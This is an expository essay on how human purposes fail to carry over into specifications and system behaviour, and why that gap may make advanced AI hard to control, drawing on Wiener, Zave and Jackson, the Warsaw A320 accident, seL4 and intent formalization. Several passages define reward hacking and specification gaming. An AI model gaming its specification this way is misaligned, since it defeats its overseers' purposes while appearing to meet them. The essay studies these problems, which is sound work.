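# Specifying human purposes to computers: why the gap between specification and behaviour makes AI hard to control

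## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

People write computer programs for purposes, such as paying staff on time or keeping aircraft apart. The computer receives a specification, which is narrower than the purpose. A specification is whatever someone writes down for the machine or its builders to satisfy, such as rules, tests, a score to maximise or instructions in English. The system's behaviour is everything it then does across the situations it encounters. A specification gap is any mismatch between the purpose and the behaviour, whether it arises in writing the specification or in carrying it out.

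Software engineers have dealt with such gaps for decades. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm, now study these gaps in systems that learn from data. Some suspect that the gap makes advanced AI hard to control. Control here means the ability to set a system's aims, see what it does, and correct or stop it in time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that blocks calls. The purpose is what customers want, which is to filter out annoying calls from call centres. The specification tells the developers to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it at fixed intervals, and block any incoming call from a number on the list. The program is the set of instructions that a phone executes to do this. Even a program that meets this specification can fail the purpose, because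 the blacklist records numbers and not whether the calls are annoying. A call centre that took a new number yesterday gets through until the next update, while a clinic that books appointments through a call centre may be unable to reach its patients.

### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument runs as follows.

1. A program serves a purpose that lies outside it.
2. Its author writes a compact specification, and nobody can simply read the program's behaviour off that specification.
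3. Training, the automatic adjustment of a program by means of data, adds further steps between the author and the behaviour.
4. Where a problem comes with a verifier, a mechanical check on proposed solutions, the check exposes many mismatches. Problems such as poverty have no verifier.
5. People want AI to act on problems such as poverty, where mismatches may go uncorrected.

Therefore advanced AI is hard to control.

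This form of the argument is a reconstruction, since its pieces come from separate literatures. It is also looser than a proof, because it concludes only that control is difficult, not impossible, and the word "may" in the fifth premise leaves room for other ways of catching mistakes. The first three premises concern how mismatches arise, and the last two whether anyone finds and repairs them. Someone could therefore accept that specifications always fall short and still reject the conclusion by arguing that people notice bad results and fix them, as they do with most software.

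### The machinery between author and behaviour

The call filter passes through several descriptions before a phone blocks anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a hierarchy that runs from intention to specification, then to an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure), to source code that programmers can read, to machine code that a processor can execute, and finally to the physical running of the machine. Each step that turns one description into another is a layer of indirection, meaning that the author controls the result only through that step. Each level also leaves the next one partly open (underdetermination), because many algorithms satisfy one specification and many programs express one algorithm. For example, the rules for the call filter do not specify what the phone should do when a call arrives halfway through an update, so someone or something at a lower level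 determines it.

Machine learning replaces part of this hand-written chain. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe it through the CAPTCHA test, in which a website asks a visitor to pick the picture tiles that contain, say, a traffic light. Engineers who want a program to do this do not write rules for recognising traffic lights. They choose a model, a formula with a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and an objective function that scores how well the model does. A simple objective function is the error rate:

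error(θ) = tiles the model mislabels ÷ tiles in the training set

where θ stands for the parameters. A model that mislabels 30 tiles out of 1,000 scores 0.03. Training changes θ little by little so that the score falls. The engineers write the objective function and supply the tiles, but the training process sets the parameters. What they wanted, moreover, was a model that labels any tile correctly, and the formula mentions only the tiles they had collected. The error rate is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they want.

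In reinforcement learning the score comes from acting. A learner interacts with an environment, receives rewards from time to time, and aims, in the definition that Arbital's *The steering problem* gives, to maximise their discounted sum:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here each r is a reward, and γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose engineers train a robot to carry a mug to a table. It gets 10 points for arriving and loses 1 point for every second it takes. Ignoring the discount, a four-second delivery earns 6 points and an eight-second delivery earns 2, so training favours faster deliveries.

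A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, starts from a different proxy. Its objective function rewards it for predicting the next word in a text. For example, it scores well if it gives "mat" a high probability after "the cat sat on the". Rudner and Toner call next-word prediction a powerful but far from perfect proxy for giving a sensible response to any prompt.

A verifier checks a finished answer. A short program can check a completed sudoku by testing whether each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. It needs no information about who filled in the grid or how, and it catches every error. Checks on systems that act in the world need more. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, lists three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a mathematical description of which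 effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The first is trivial for a sudoku, because there is nothing to model beyond the grid.

No such check exists for running an academic conference, the task that Arbital gives a capable AI. People could try to specify exactly what makes a conference good, but their requirements are too many and too varied. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers, but then it would never do better than they do. Or they could tell it to maximise the participants' satisfaction, but a thorough survey would add greatly to the cost of the conference, and a superficial one would produce a conference that is good in superficial ways. The essay contrasts such tasks with predicting or planning well, which have exact definitions, and adds that faster computers would not help anyone to define "be as useful as possible". It warns that the result could be a lopsided world,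 full of machines that build bigger factories and better widgets because people knew how to specify those goals.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened the safety research blog of the AI company DeepMind with a post that sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). A lot of later work uses these terms. Rudner and Toner explain them with the example of a robot that moves a mug.

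The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that fully matches what the designer wants. In the mug example, this means that the mug reaches its new place within a certain time and nothing breaks. The design specification is what the designer actually builds into the system. For the mug, it could be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once the robot is at work.

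The first two descriptions already differ. The ideal includes an unbroken mug, but the formula has no term for breakage, so a robot that slams the mug down quickly in the right place scores well. Other failures appear only when the robot runs. It may knock over a glass that its camera missed, even though the formula rewards keeping clear of objects. Rewriting the formula would prevent the slamming, but it would not help the robot detect the glass.

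Authors differ on how much the word "specification" covers. Rudner and Toner confine it to the objective function. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which credits Ortega and Maini for the distinction between ideal and design specifications, also includes the training environment and algorithm. Training the mug robot only in rooms without glassware is an error on either usage, but it counts as a specification error only on the broad one. The broad usage suits the argument better because the argument's third premise is about everything that training puts between the author and the system's behaviour.

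The concept of an ideal specification also assumes that the designer has a complete set of wishes before anyone describes them, and that the designer's wishes are the ones that count.

### Building the right system

Systems engineers distinguish validation, which asks whether a specification was worth meeting, from verification, which asks whether the system meets it. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, defines specification as a specific definition of desired system behaviour. Validation means ensuring that the specification and the final system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). Verification means giving reasons or guarantees that the system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?").

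For the call filter, verification means checking the code against the blacklist rules, and validation means asking customers whether they still get unwanted calls. An app can pass verification but fail validation, and checking the code against the rules cannot reveal that failure. A verifier, in the sense of the fourth premise, automates a comparison with a written standard, so it is only as good as that standard.

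Song and colleagues say that their glossary only sets out how they use terms, and that they don't claim their definitions are better than others. They use "control", for instance, to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, which excludes setting its aims. They also separate systems that answer to one person from systems that answer to many. One person's wishes are hard to capture because they shift with context and sometimes contradict each other. When a system answers to many people, they disagree about how it should behave. Song and colleagues call this disagreement "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", though they point to voting as an accepted way of living with it.

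A newer scheme divides the territory more finely. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, starts from what stakeholders want, which it labels I, and the requirements they state, R. It distinguishes the real world, W, from the model of the world that developers and tests assume, M. An evaluation, E, then accepts or rejects a program, P. Three gaps follow, and the call filter can illustrate each:

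- The requirement gap lies between R and I. Customers wanted an end to pestering, and the stated requirements mention only call centres, so a persistent lone salesman gets through.
- The model gap lies between M and W. The developers assume that callers display their true numbers, and some callers fake them.
- An evaluation gap exists when E accepts P although P violates R in some situation that M allows. The tests try only domestic numbers, and the code mishandles a blacklisted number with a foreign prefix.

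The paper treats R as a partial snapshot of I, because people often discover what they want only by using the program. It defines reward hacking as a special case of false acceptance, in which an optimisation process selects a program because a requirement gap or a model gap lets it score better on E. The broader term "specification gaming" means meeting a specification as written while defeating its purpose.

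### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is a warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He held that programming leaves designers without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers-playing program, disputed this. The machine's speed makes this loss of understanding worse. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who cannot effectively interfere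 with a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wrote that asking for the wrong thing is most serious when the process that grants the wish is indirect and nobody can tell how far it has succeeded until the very end. People usually get what they want by comparing intermediate results with their expectations and turning back before it is too late. They can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect before it finishes. Wiener thought a poor grasp of human purposes had been fairly harmless in the past only because engineers lacked the power to act on it thoroughly.

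Programmers knew a more ordinary version of the difficulty. *System Analysis and Programming*, a Scientific American article by the computer scientist Christopher Strachey, describes stating a problem in a language acceptable to a computer as "primarily intuitive rather than formal".

Adam Elkus combined the technical and social warnings in a 2019 essay, *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*. He takes from Wiener the conditions under which a machine can learn to outplay its designer: the legal moves are knowable, an unambiguous criterion scores them as better or worse, and the machine can adjust its moves to score higher. He then asks who the designer is and whose needs the design serves. One of his examples is Jessica, a teenager in a vignette by the security writer SwiftOnSecurity. She has a hand-me-down laptop and can't afford antivirus software, and the laptop ends up secretly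 recording her. Security engineers had planned for military and corporate clients facing well-financed attackers, so their products could meet all of those clients' requirements and still be of no use to her.

Elkus then turns to Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who argued in 1973 that problems of social policy have no definitive description and no objectively correct answer. Together with Wiener's conditions, their claim implies that social problems lack the unambiguous criterion of merit that a learning machine needs. The fourth and fifth premises depend on both the claim and the conditions.

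Elkus does not draw the argument's conclusion. He grants that fears of machines escaping their makers contain "more than an uncomfortable grain of truth", but he finds the more extreme versions circular, and he mocks the habit of imagining an unstoppable adversary and then looking for mathematics to stop it. The possibility he considers darkest comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. People take up a technology to improve their lives, adapt to its faults until they forget they are faults, and end up unable to do without it. People can lose control this way even when the machine does exactly what its makers specified.

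## How a human purpose becomes a written specification

### One program, two purposes

The argument's first premise is that a program serves a purpose that lies outside it. In 1978 the philosopher Jerry Fodor, following a suggestion by Rey, described one computer that simulates the Six Day War and another that plays chess, with both going through exactly the same internal steps. Somebody who inspected every step could not tell which machine was which, because the difference lies in how the users interpret the numbers. One user reads a certain number as a tank in the Sinai, and the other reads it as a rook. Rapaport (2015) quotes the example in *On the Relation of Computing to the World* and asks whether the machines run one algorithm or two.

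Fodor's pair is imaginary, but Rapaport gives a real one. A method for analysing X-ray diffraction data also solves sudoku puzzles, with a few modifications. He borrows a numerical example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, in which a program computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Given the numerals 115 and 20, it returns 5, which is right for a user who reads them in base 10. For a user who reads them in base 13, they stand for 187 and 26, which have no common divisor above 1, so the answer is wrong even though the machine has done exactly the same thing.

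A programmer can write some of this interpretation into the machine. Common Lisp has a setting for the base in which it reads numerals, and changing it to 13 lets the same few lines of code handle the second user's numbers correctly. Real programs also contain comments and names such as "monthly salary", from which a reader can guess what the program is for. But the user still has to know what the output stands for, and replacing every meaningful name with a random one doesn't change how the program runs.

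Philosophers disagree over whether a purpose belongs to the definition of an algorithm. Robin Hill holds that an algorithm has the form "to achieve goal G, do procedure P", because a prospective user needs some understanding of the task. Rapaport thinks that "do P" can be enough. He recalls filling in a spreadsheet on his teaching assistant's instructions with no idea that he was adding two numbers, and the spreadsheet still added them. Even if G is part of the algorithm, a computer executes only P, and it can do so without achieving G. Rapaport once watched a robot pick up a misplaced block and drop it. The program carried on "perfectly", because it was written on the assumption that its actions always worked.

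### What makes a fault a fault

If the code does not determine the program's purpose, it does not determine what counts as a bug either. Even a crash is a fault only by some standard, since engineers write programs that crash on purpose to test whether other software recovers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines malfunction as a system's failure to behave as its specification requires. A description becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", a phrase the entry takes from the computer scientist Raymond Turner. A programmer therefore corrects a payroll program that does not match its specification, whereas a meteorologist corrects a weather model that does not match the weather.

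This relation holds at every level from intention to running machine. A program is judged against its specification and also serves as a specification for the processor that runs it. When a payroll system underpays someone, the processor may have departed from the code, the code may have departed from the specification, or the specification may never have matched what the employer wanted. In the last case people revise the specification, so it is a provisional standard, subject to the purpose it was written to serve.

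Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, rejects the idea that computations themselves go wrong. On his account, there are hardware problems and programming errors, but neither is a distinct kind of computational malfunction. This is compatible with the premise and may even support it, because calling something a programming error requires a view of what the program should have done, and that view has to come from outside the computation.

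### Where purposes come from, and whose count

In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, the software designer Stephen Wolfram (2016) argues that people get their purposes from their particular history: their biology, psychology and culture. Sophisticated computation cannot be the source, because he believes that brains, clouds and many other natural systems carry out computations of broadly equal sophistication. A box on a desk that thought as well as a brain would lack that human history, so somebody would have to tell it what to aim at. Purposes also change as history does, so a person from a thousand years ago would find it crazy to spend an hour walking on a treadmill.

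Wolfram asserts more than he shows. The equivalence between brains and clouds is his own scientific thesis, and his claim that the invention of goals cannot be automated depends on what counts as inventing a goal. The premise requires only the weaker point that the standard for judging a program comes from people. Even if that is true, a machine may not behave as though it had the purpose people gave it.

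Having a purpose is also different from being able to write it down. Wolfram found this when he wrote exercises for a programming textbook. He knew the code he wanted students to produce, but his English descriptions of the harder exercises were ornate and over-precise, like a patent. He concluded that natural language suits the things people ordinarily encounter and that more elaborate goals need a language designed for them.

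Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide the process of turning a purpose into action into three steps, each of which can fail. The principal, who delegates the task, has to identify her goals. She then has to convey them to the agent who will do the work, and the agent has to translate them into actions. The agent also needs some freedom, because there is little point in delegating to someone with better knowledge or more time and then dictating every move. But with that freedom, an agent who misunderstands the goals can do damage.

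Korinek and Balwit's main distinction is between two kinds of alignment with different principals, the parties whose goals an AI system should pursue. In direct alignment, the system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effect on others. In social alignment, it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. Korinek and Balwit give an example of each kind of failure. Ted builds a system to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the training data to keep it free of racial bias. The system picks up correlates of race, such as names, addresses and schools, and makes biased decisions anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a system that recommends posts to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves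 it running. This is a failure of social alignment, since the system does what Mark wants despite its effect on society.

There is no specification gap when the network is measured against Mark's purpose, but there is a large one when it is measured against the purposes of the people who use it or live alongside its users. Whether a gap exists depends on whose purpose is the standard, and better engineering cannot decide whose it should be. Korinek and Balwit consider a complete ranking of outcomes by social welfare unattainable in practice, so they settle for a partial ranking that covers the cases where society's preferences are clear enough. They look to laws, norms and markets to hold operators to it.

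In a large organisation, it can be hard to say even what the operator wants. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) imagines how a wish for peace might reach a programmer. The people want peace, which the President takes to mean a strong defence. The Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. The weapons designers want a system to monitor radar signals, and the computer companies hear that it must respond to six kinds of radar pattern. The engineers are told to build signal amplifiers with certain characteristics, and a technician writes a program that distinguishes two volts from four. Smith asks whose intention counts if a correct program is one that does what was intended. The technician's program may perfectly meet the only standard the technician was given.

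### From a requirement to a specification

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers in software engineering, gave the relation between purpose and specification a logical form in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). A requirement, R, states the purpose as a condition on the world. A specification, S, states what the machine must do, in terms of things that the machine can sense or affect. Between the two stands domain knowledge, K, which consists of facts about the world that hold whether or not anyone builds the machine. The specification is adequate if

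K, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from K and S together. For the call filter, R could be that no call centre reaches the customer and S that the phone rejects every number on the blacklist. R follows only with the help of a K such as "every call centre rings from a number on the blacklist". The developers can implement S flawlessly, and the customer will still get unwanted calls on any day when K is false.

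An aircraft accident shows how much can rest on K. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Besides its wheel brakes, an airliner slows down with ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to remove lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and with thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Either could be disastrous in flight, so the A320's computers locked them until the aircraft was on the ground. A computer has no direct way to sense that an aircraft is on the ground. It could sense the load on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels. For the spoilers, the logic amounted to this:

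- R: the spoilers can deploy once the aircraft has landed, and not before.
- S: unlock the spoilers if each of the two main landing-gear legs carries at least 6.3 tonnes, or if the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots.
- K: once the aircraft has landed, the legs carry that load or the wheels turn that fast; in flight, neither happens.

Given K, a system that satisfies S satisfies R. The thrust reversers had a stricter rule, which accepted only the load on both legs.

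The crew at Warsaw expected a crosswind and came in with one wing low, as pilots are taught to do. The right leg touched down about 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left leg followed some nine seconds later, at about 1,525 metres. Until then, the left leg carried no load, and the right wheels were aquaplaning, sliding on a film of water without spinning up to speed. The aircraft had landed, but neither signal indicated it. The first half of K was false, and the spoilers and reversers stayed locked until the aircraft had used more than half the runway.

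The computers followed S throughout. A proof that the code met S would have succeeded, and no test of the code against S would have found a fault. Both signals failed in the same landing, though each may have looked like a safeguard for the other. The banked approach kept the left leg off the ground, and water on the runway kept the right wheels from spinning up. A lower load threshold would have detected some landings sooner but given weaker protection against deployment in the air. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions after a wind shear warning, but also said the aircraft's design had limited the crew's ability to brake.

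Ted's hiring system fails in the same place. His R was that race should not influence the decisions, and his S was to leave race out of the data. He connected the two with an unwritten assumption that a system cannot sort people by race if it has no variable for race.

### What a proof covers and what it takes on trust

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing checks only some inputs. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do only what an abstract specification allows. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including time spent developing reusable tools and methods.

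That proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code faithfully, that about 600 lines of assembly code were right, that the kernel started up properly, and that the hardware worked as described. Engineers call such assumptions the trusted base, which includes every part of a system or its tools where a mistake could lead them to accept something that does not do what they intended. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code, which removed the compiler from the trusted base. The specification has to stay in it, because it is the standard used to check everything else in the proof.

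Smith had made this objection 25 years earlier. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were in fact reflecting off the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat did not believe the report, because tensions were low, the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argues that a proof of the system's correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers base a computer system on a model of the world, which has to leave out most of the world to be usable, and this model left out the moon. A proof connects the program to the model, but the program acts in the world, and in Smith's view nobody has a theory of how the model connects to the world.

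Smith also argues that almost nothing about human behaviour can be proved, so designers who want a provable system have a reason to leave humans out of its decisions. But human judgement, which was not part of the program, stopped the alarm at Thule from going further. Designers can instead specify the system relative to its operators' actions, but Smith says they then tend to prove only that a certain wire will carry three volts, when what matters is that a missile is launched only if an attack is real.

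Peter Ladkin thinks Smith overreaches, and says so in his 1996 reply, *Limiting Program Verification*. He writes that he would certainly sleep more easily if someone had proved all those defence systems correct. He also denies that abstraction always distorts. An engineer who tests a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel works with a separate object that may differ from the real one, but someone who counts five oranges in a bowl attends to a feature the bowl actually has, and can reason about it exactly. The worry about models hardly arises for a system that does pure mathematics, because mathematics is its subject. For human operators, Ladkin proposes a conditional specification, which states that the system will behave as required if they do what their manual says. He points out that formal specifications already exist for parts of the A320's flight crew manual.

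However, both accept the point that matters for the first premise, that a proof of correctness does not guarantee that a program does what people intend. Ladkin says that nearly everyone in software engineering accepts it too. He writes that requirements cannot be verified in anything like the way code can, because someone has to find out what users want and match a formal statement to it. His conditional has the same form as Zave and Jackson's formula. It makes the reasoning rigorous, but someone must still ensure that the "if" part is true, which it was not at Warsaw.

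Smith's doubts about size have held up less well. In 1985 he said verification was limited to programs of several hundred lines, while the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield then under discussion, was expected to need ten million or more. The proof of seL4 exceeded his limit by more than a factor of ten, which supports Ladkin's refusal to assume that large systems would always be out of reach. But a bigger proof still does not show that the model matches the world. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist whom egdaylight quotes in a blog post, claims that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Warsaw and Thule fit her claim, but two cases chosen as illustrations cannot show what share of accidents have this cause.

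Verification is still useful, because if a system can go wrong in two places and a proof rules out one, engineers and attackers both know to look at the other. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* applies this reasoning to security, arguing that a proof stops attacks that exploit a difference between specification and implementation, but not those that exploit a difference between specification and world. It recommends formal verification as one layer of defence among several.

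### Only the user can say

Programmers used to encounter the gap between purpose and specification while writing the code themselves. Many now describe what they want in a sentence or two, and an AI system writes the program, sometimes without anyone reading it. In *Intent Formalization*, a research agenda from Microsoft Research, Shuvendu Lahiri (2026) argues that this leaves a shortage of reliable statements of what the code should do. He proposes that AI systems help produce these by translating informal requests into formal specifications that a computer can check. Such specifications range from single test cases, through conditions that the program must satisfy for all inputs, to complete specifications in special-purpose languages, which software can turn into correct code automatically.

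Lahiri's opening example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person wants 1, 2, 3, 4, with a single copy of each number. Another wants 1, 3, 4, with the repeated number gone. A language model typically returns code for the first reading, which looks right to both of them. Lahiri offers a postcondition for the second reading, meaning a statement that must be true of the output. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list, and every number that occurs exactly once in the original must be in the result. This rules out the first reading but does not quite capture the second, because it allows the output to repeat a number, as in 1, 3, 4, 4.

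Experts miss such holes too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the elements that two lists have in common. It required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, because there is nothing in the result to break either rule. The fix was to also require that everything appearing in both lists be in the result.

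An automatic check found this hole by testing the specification instead of the program. In Lahiri's terms, a specification is sound if it accepts every correct pair of input and output in a set of tests. It is complete to the extent that it rejects those pairs when the outputs are changed to wrong ones. For example, if the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3], and four wrong answers are [], [2], [3] and [2, 3, 5]. The original specification rejects only the last, so it scores one in four for completeness. With the converse added, it rejects all four.

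Checking a specification depends on somebody knowing the right answers. The logician J. Barkley Rosser, quoted at the start of De Millo, Perlis and Lipton's (1979) critique of program verification, asked how anyone who offers a precise definition of a vague intuition intends to show that the two are the same. The question also applies to mathematical statements that miss their intended meaning. Lahiri's answer for software is that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. Automatic checks can be better than expert reviewers at spotting when a specification disagrees with a set of examples, but the examples are themselves small specifications, and somebody has to confirm that they are right.

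If only the user can judge, it makes sense to ask the user good questions. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs for a request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It shows the user such a case and asks whether the output is right. For example, a user who wants the shared elements of two lists might be asked whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

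The gain is large, but the study was small and used short, self-contained benchmark problems. TiCoder also asks the user only about points where the candidates disagree, so it can't detect a misreading that they all share. In other work on the agenda, postconditions written by language models caught only one in eight of the real bugs in a collection drawn from large Java projects, though these included some that an established tool had missed.

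Lahiri's principle also faces two problems. A user who approves a specification today may reject the result next month, after seeing the program run. And the user is only one of the people the program affects. Mark, for example, would approve the specification of his recommendation system without hesitation, but other people it affects might not.

### Leaving human values out of the top-level specification

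If users find it this hard to specify a list of numbers, formally specifying human values looks hopeless. Adam Chlipala, an engineer who specialises in formal verification, argues that organisations should routinely regenerate their software from formal specifications, since natural language is inherently ambiguous. For advanced AI, though, he responds to the difficulty of specifying human values by suggesting that we try to write a top-level specification that does not mention human beings.

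Chlipala's reason is that a complicated specification complicates the program that has to satisfy it, and both make the proof harder. If a specification covers N concerns and each may interact with every other, the number of cases to prove grows roughly as N². Ten concerns, for example, make 45 pairs. Evolution never selected human values for being easy to express in code, and Chlipala compares human beings to a legacy system, the old and poorly documented software that engineers dread specifying.

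Verification engineers have a method for removing complicated things from what they have to trust, and Chlipala hopes to extend it. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* explains the method with a light bulb that its owner controls over the internet. A compiler translates the application into machine code, and a processor runs that code. Each boundary between layers has its own specification, which may be far longer than the application's. If engineers verify each layer separately, a mistake in any of these specifications can ruin the result. For instance, an application may assume that reading the 101st item of a 100-item list returns a harmless default value, while the compiler treats that read as forbidden and may generate code that does anything. If engineers prove the whole stack together, such a disagreement makes some part of the proof fail. They then have to trust only the top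 specification, which says what the bulb should do, and the bottom one, which describes the hardware.

Chlipala wants to treat people as one of the middle layers. A future AI system could build a detailed model of people and prove that the model helps it pursue a simpler ultimate goal. Nobody would have to check the model by hand, just as nobody has to check the definition of the programming language inside the light bulb.

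The simpler goal is hard to find. A light bulb has an obvious one, since a page is enough to specify when it should be on. Chlipala's proposal does not include a counterpart for AI, and he allows that people may not be clever enough to find one. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* also concedes that getting the top-level specification right remains a challenge. Zave and Jackson's formula shows why the problem remains. If R concerns the welfare of people and S never mentions them, then K has to contain a reliable connection between the simpler goal and their welfare, which moves the complexity from the specification into an assumption about the world.

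When engineers prove that a whole stack meets the specification at the top, they can treat any mistake left in the middle layers as harmless, because the proof holds anyway. But if that specification leaves people out, the stack might still meet it despite a mistake in the model of people, however much that mistake harmed them.

The comparison with compilers also understates the difficulty. Engineers can define exactly what each instruction in a programming language means because they design the language, but nobody designed human beings. Chlipala acknowledges this and suggests that formally verified AI scientists might compensate by studying people. What they learned from observation would still be uncertain. The light bulb's proof assumes perfect knowledge of the layer beneath it, whereas an AI system acting in the world would have to rely on a bottom layer that it knows only in part and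 that other people may be trying to subvert.

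## Why a short program can behave in ways its author did not foresee

The argument's second premise is that nobody can tell how a program will behave simply by reading the compact description its author wrote. The oldest objection is that a computer does only what someone has told it to do. Ada Lovelace stated the best-known version in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

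Lovelace added the qualification that the Analytical Engine could solve a formula nobody had yet worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations. Her example was the moon's motion, for which astronomers' published calculations agreed fully on only about a third of some 295 coefficients. She expected the engine to eliminate the errors of calculation. A person could therefore specify every step and still not know the result until the engine had finished.

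*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) considers the objection that a machine can never take people by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out what to expect hastily or not at all. He traced the objection to the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Someone who learns the rules of chess, for instance, does not thereby learn whether White can force a win. Turing's surprises may have reflected his own ignorance rather than any originality in the machine, but that ignorance is what matters here, because the question is what a program's author foresees.

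### Wiener and Samuel

The dispute resurfaced in *Science* in 1960, when Wiener claimed that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. His main evidence was a program that played checkers. It scored possible moves by weighing factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces, then used the record of past games to adjust the weights. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought people might eventually understand any part of such a machine's behaviour, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. He compared its operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he doesn't feel his body's position. Likewise, the operator can turn the machine off but doesn't know when it is time to do so.

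Arthur Samuel replied that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes this sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" in the middle. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

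Samuel and Wiener were partly addressing different questions. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, and Wiener's is about whether anyone understands it in time. Every theorem of Euclidean geometry follows from a few axioms, so in Samuel's sense Euclid put them all there, but mathematicians took centuries to derive them. Wiener did not deny that machines follow orders. In a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, which Pessimists Archive also quotes, he predicted that machines would do what people ask and not what people ought to ask. Samuel has the stronger argument about whether machines have a will. A checkers program that beats its author is not evidence of one, and Wiener's comparison of machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters goes well beyond what he had shown.

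Samuel (1981) was still harsh about Wiener's later warnings. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he called them "an almost paranoid obsession" and said the fears behind them were largely unjustified. But he agreed with the earlier paper that computers were dangerous because they embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Someone who believes that can accept the second premise without comparing computers to genies.

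### Clear lines, unclear programs

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, attacked the objection from the programmer's side. A computer forces programmers to be exact about spelling and punctuation, but Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, calls it "perfectly false" that this gives them a precise idea of what their program will do. One of his examples is a method for finding the square root of a number X, which he attributes to Isaac Newton. Slightly condensed, it runs:

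1. Set R to 1.
2. Replace R with the average of R and X/R.
3. If R² differs from X by more than 0.001, go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, print R.

Each line of the program is clear. If X is 9, R takes the values 1, 5, 3.4, 3.02 and 3.0001, and the program stops. But it takes mathematical analysis to show that the guesses always approach the square root when X is positive. Until somebody does that analysis, Minsky says, the program is best seen as expressing a useful but poorly understood idea. If X is −3, which has no ordinary square root, R alternates between 1 and −1 and the program never stops, although no line tells it to run forever. The listing in the essay also contains an easily missed slip, made by either Minsky or a typist. Its last line prints the remaining error instead of R, so for 9 it would print about −0.0005.

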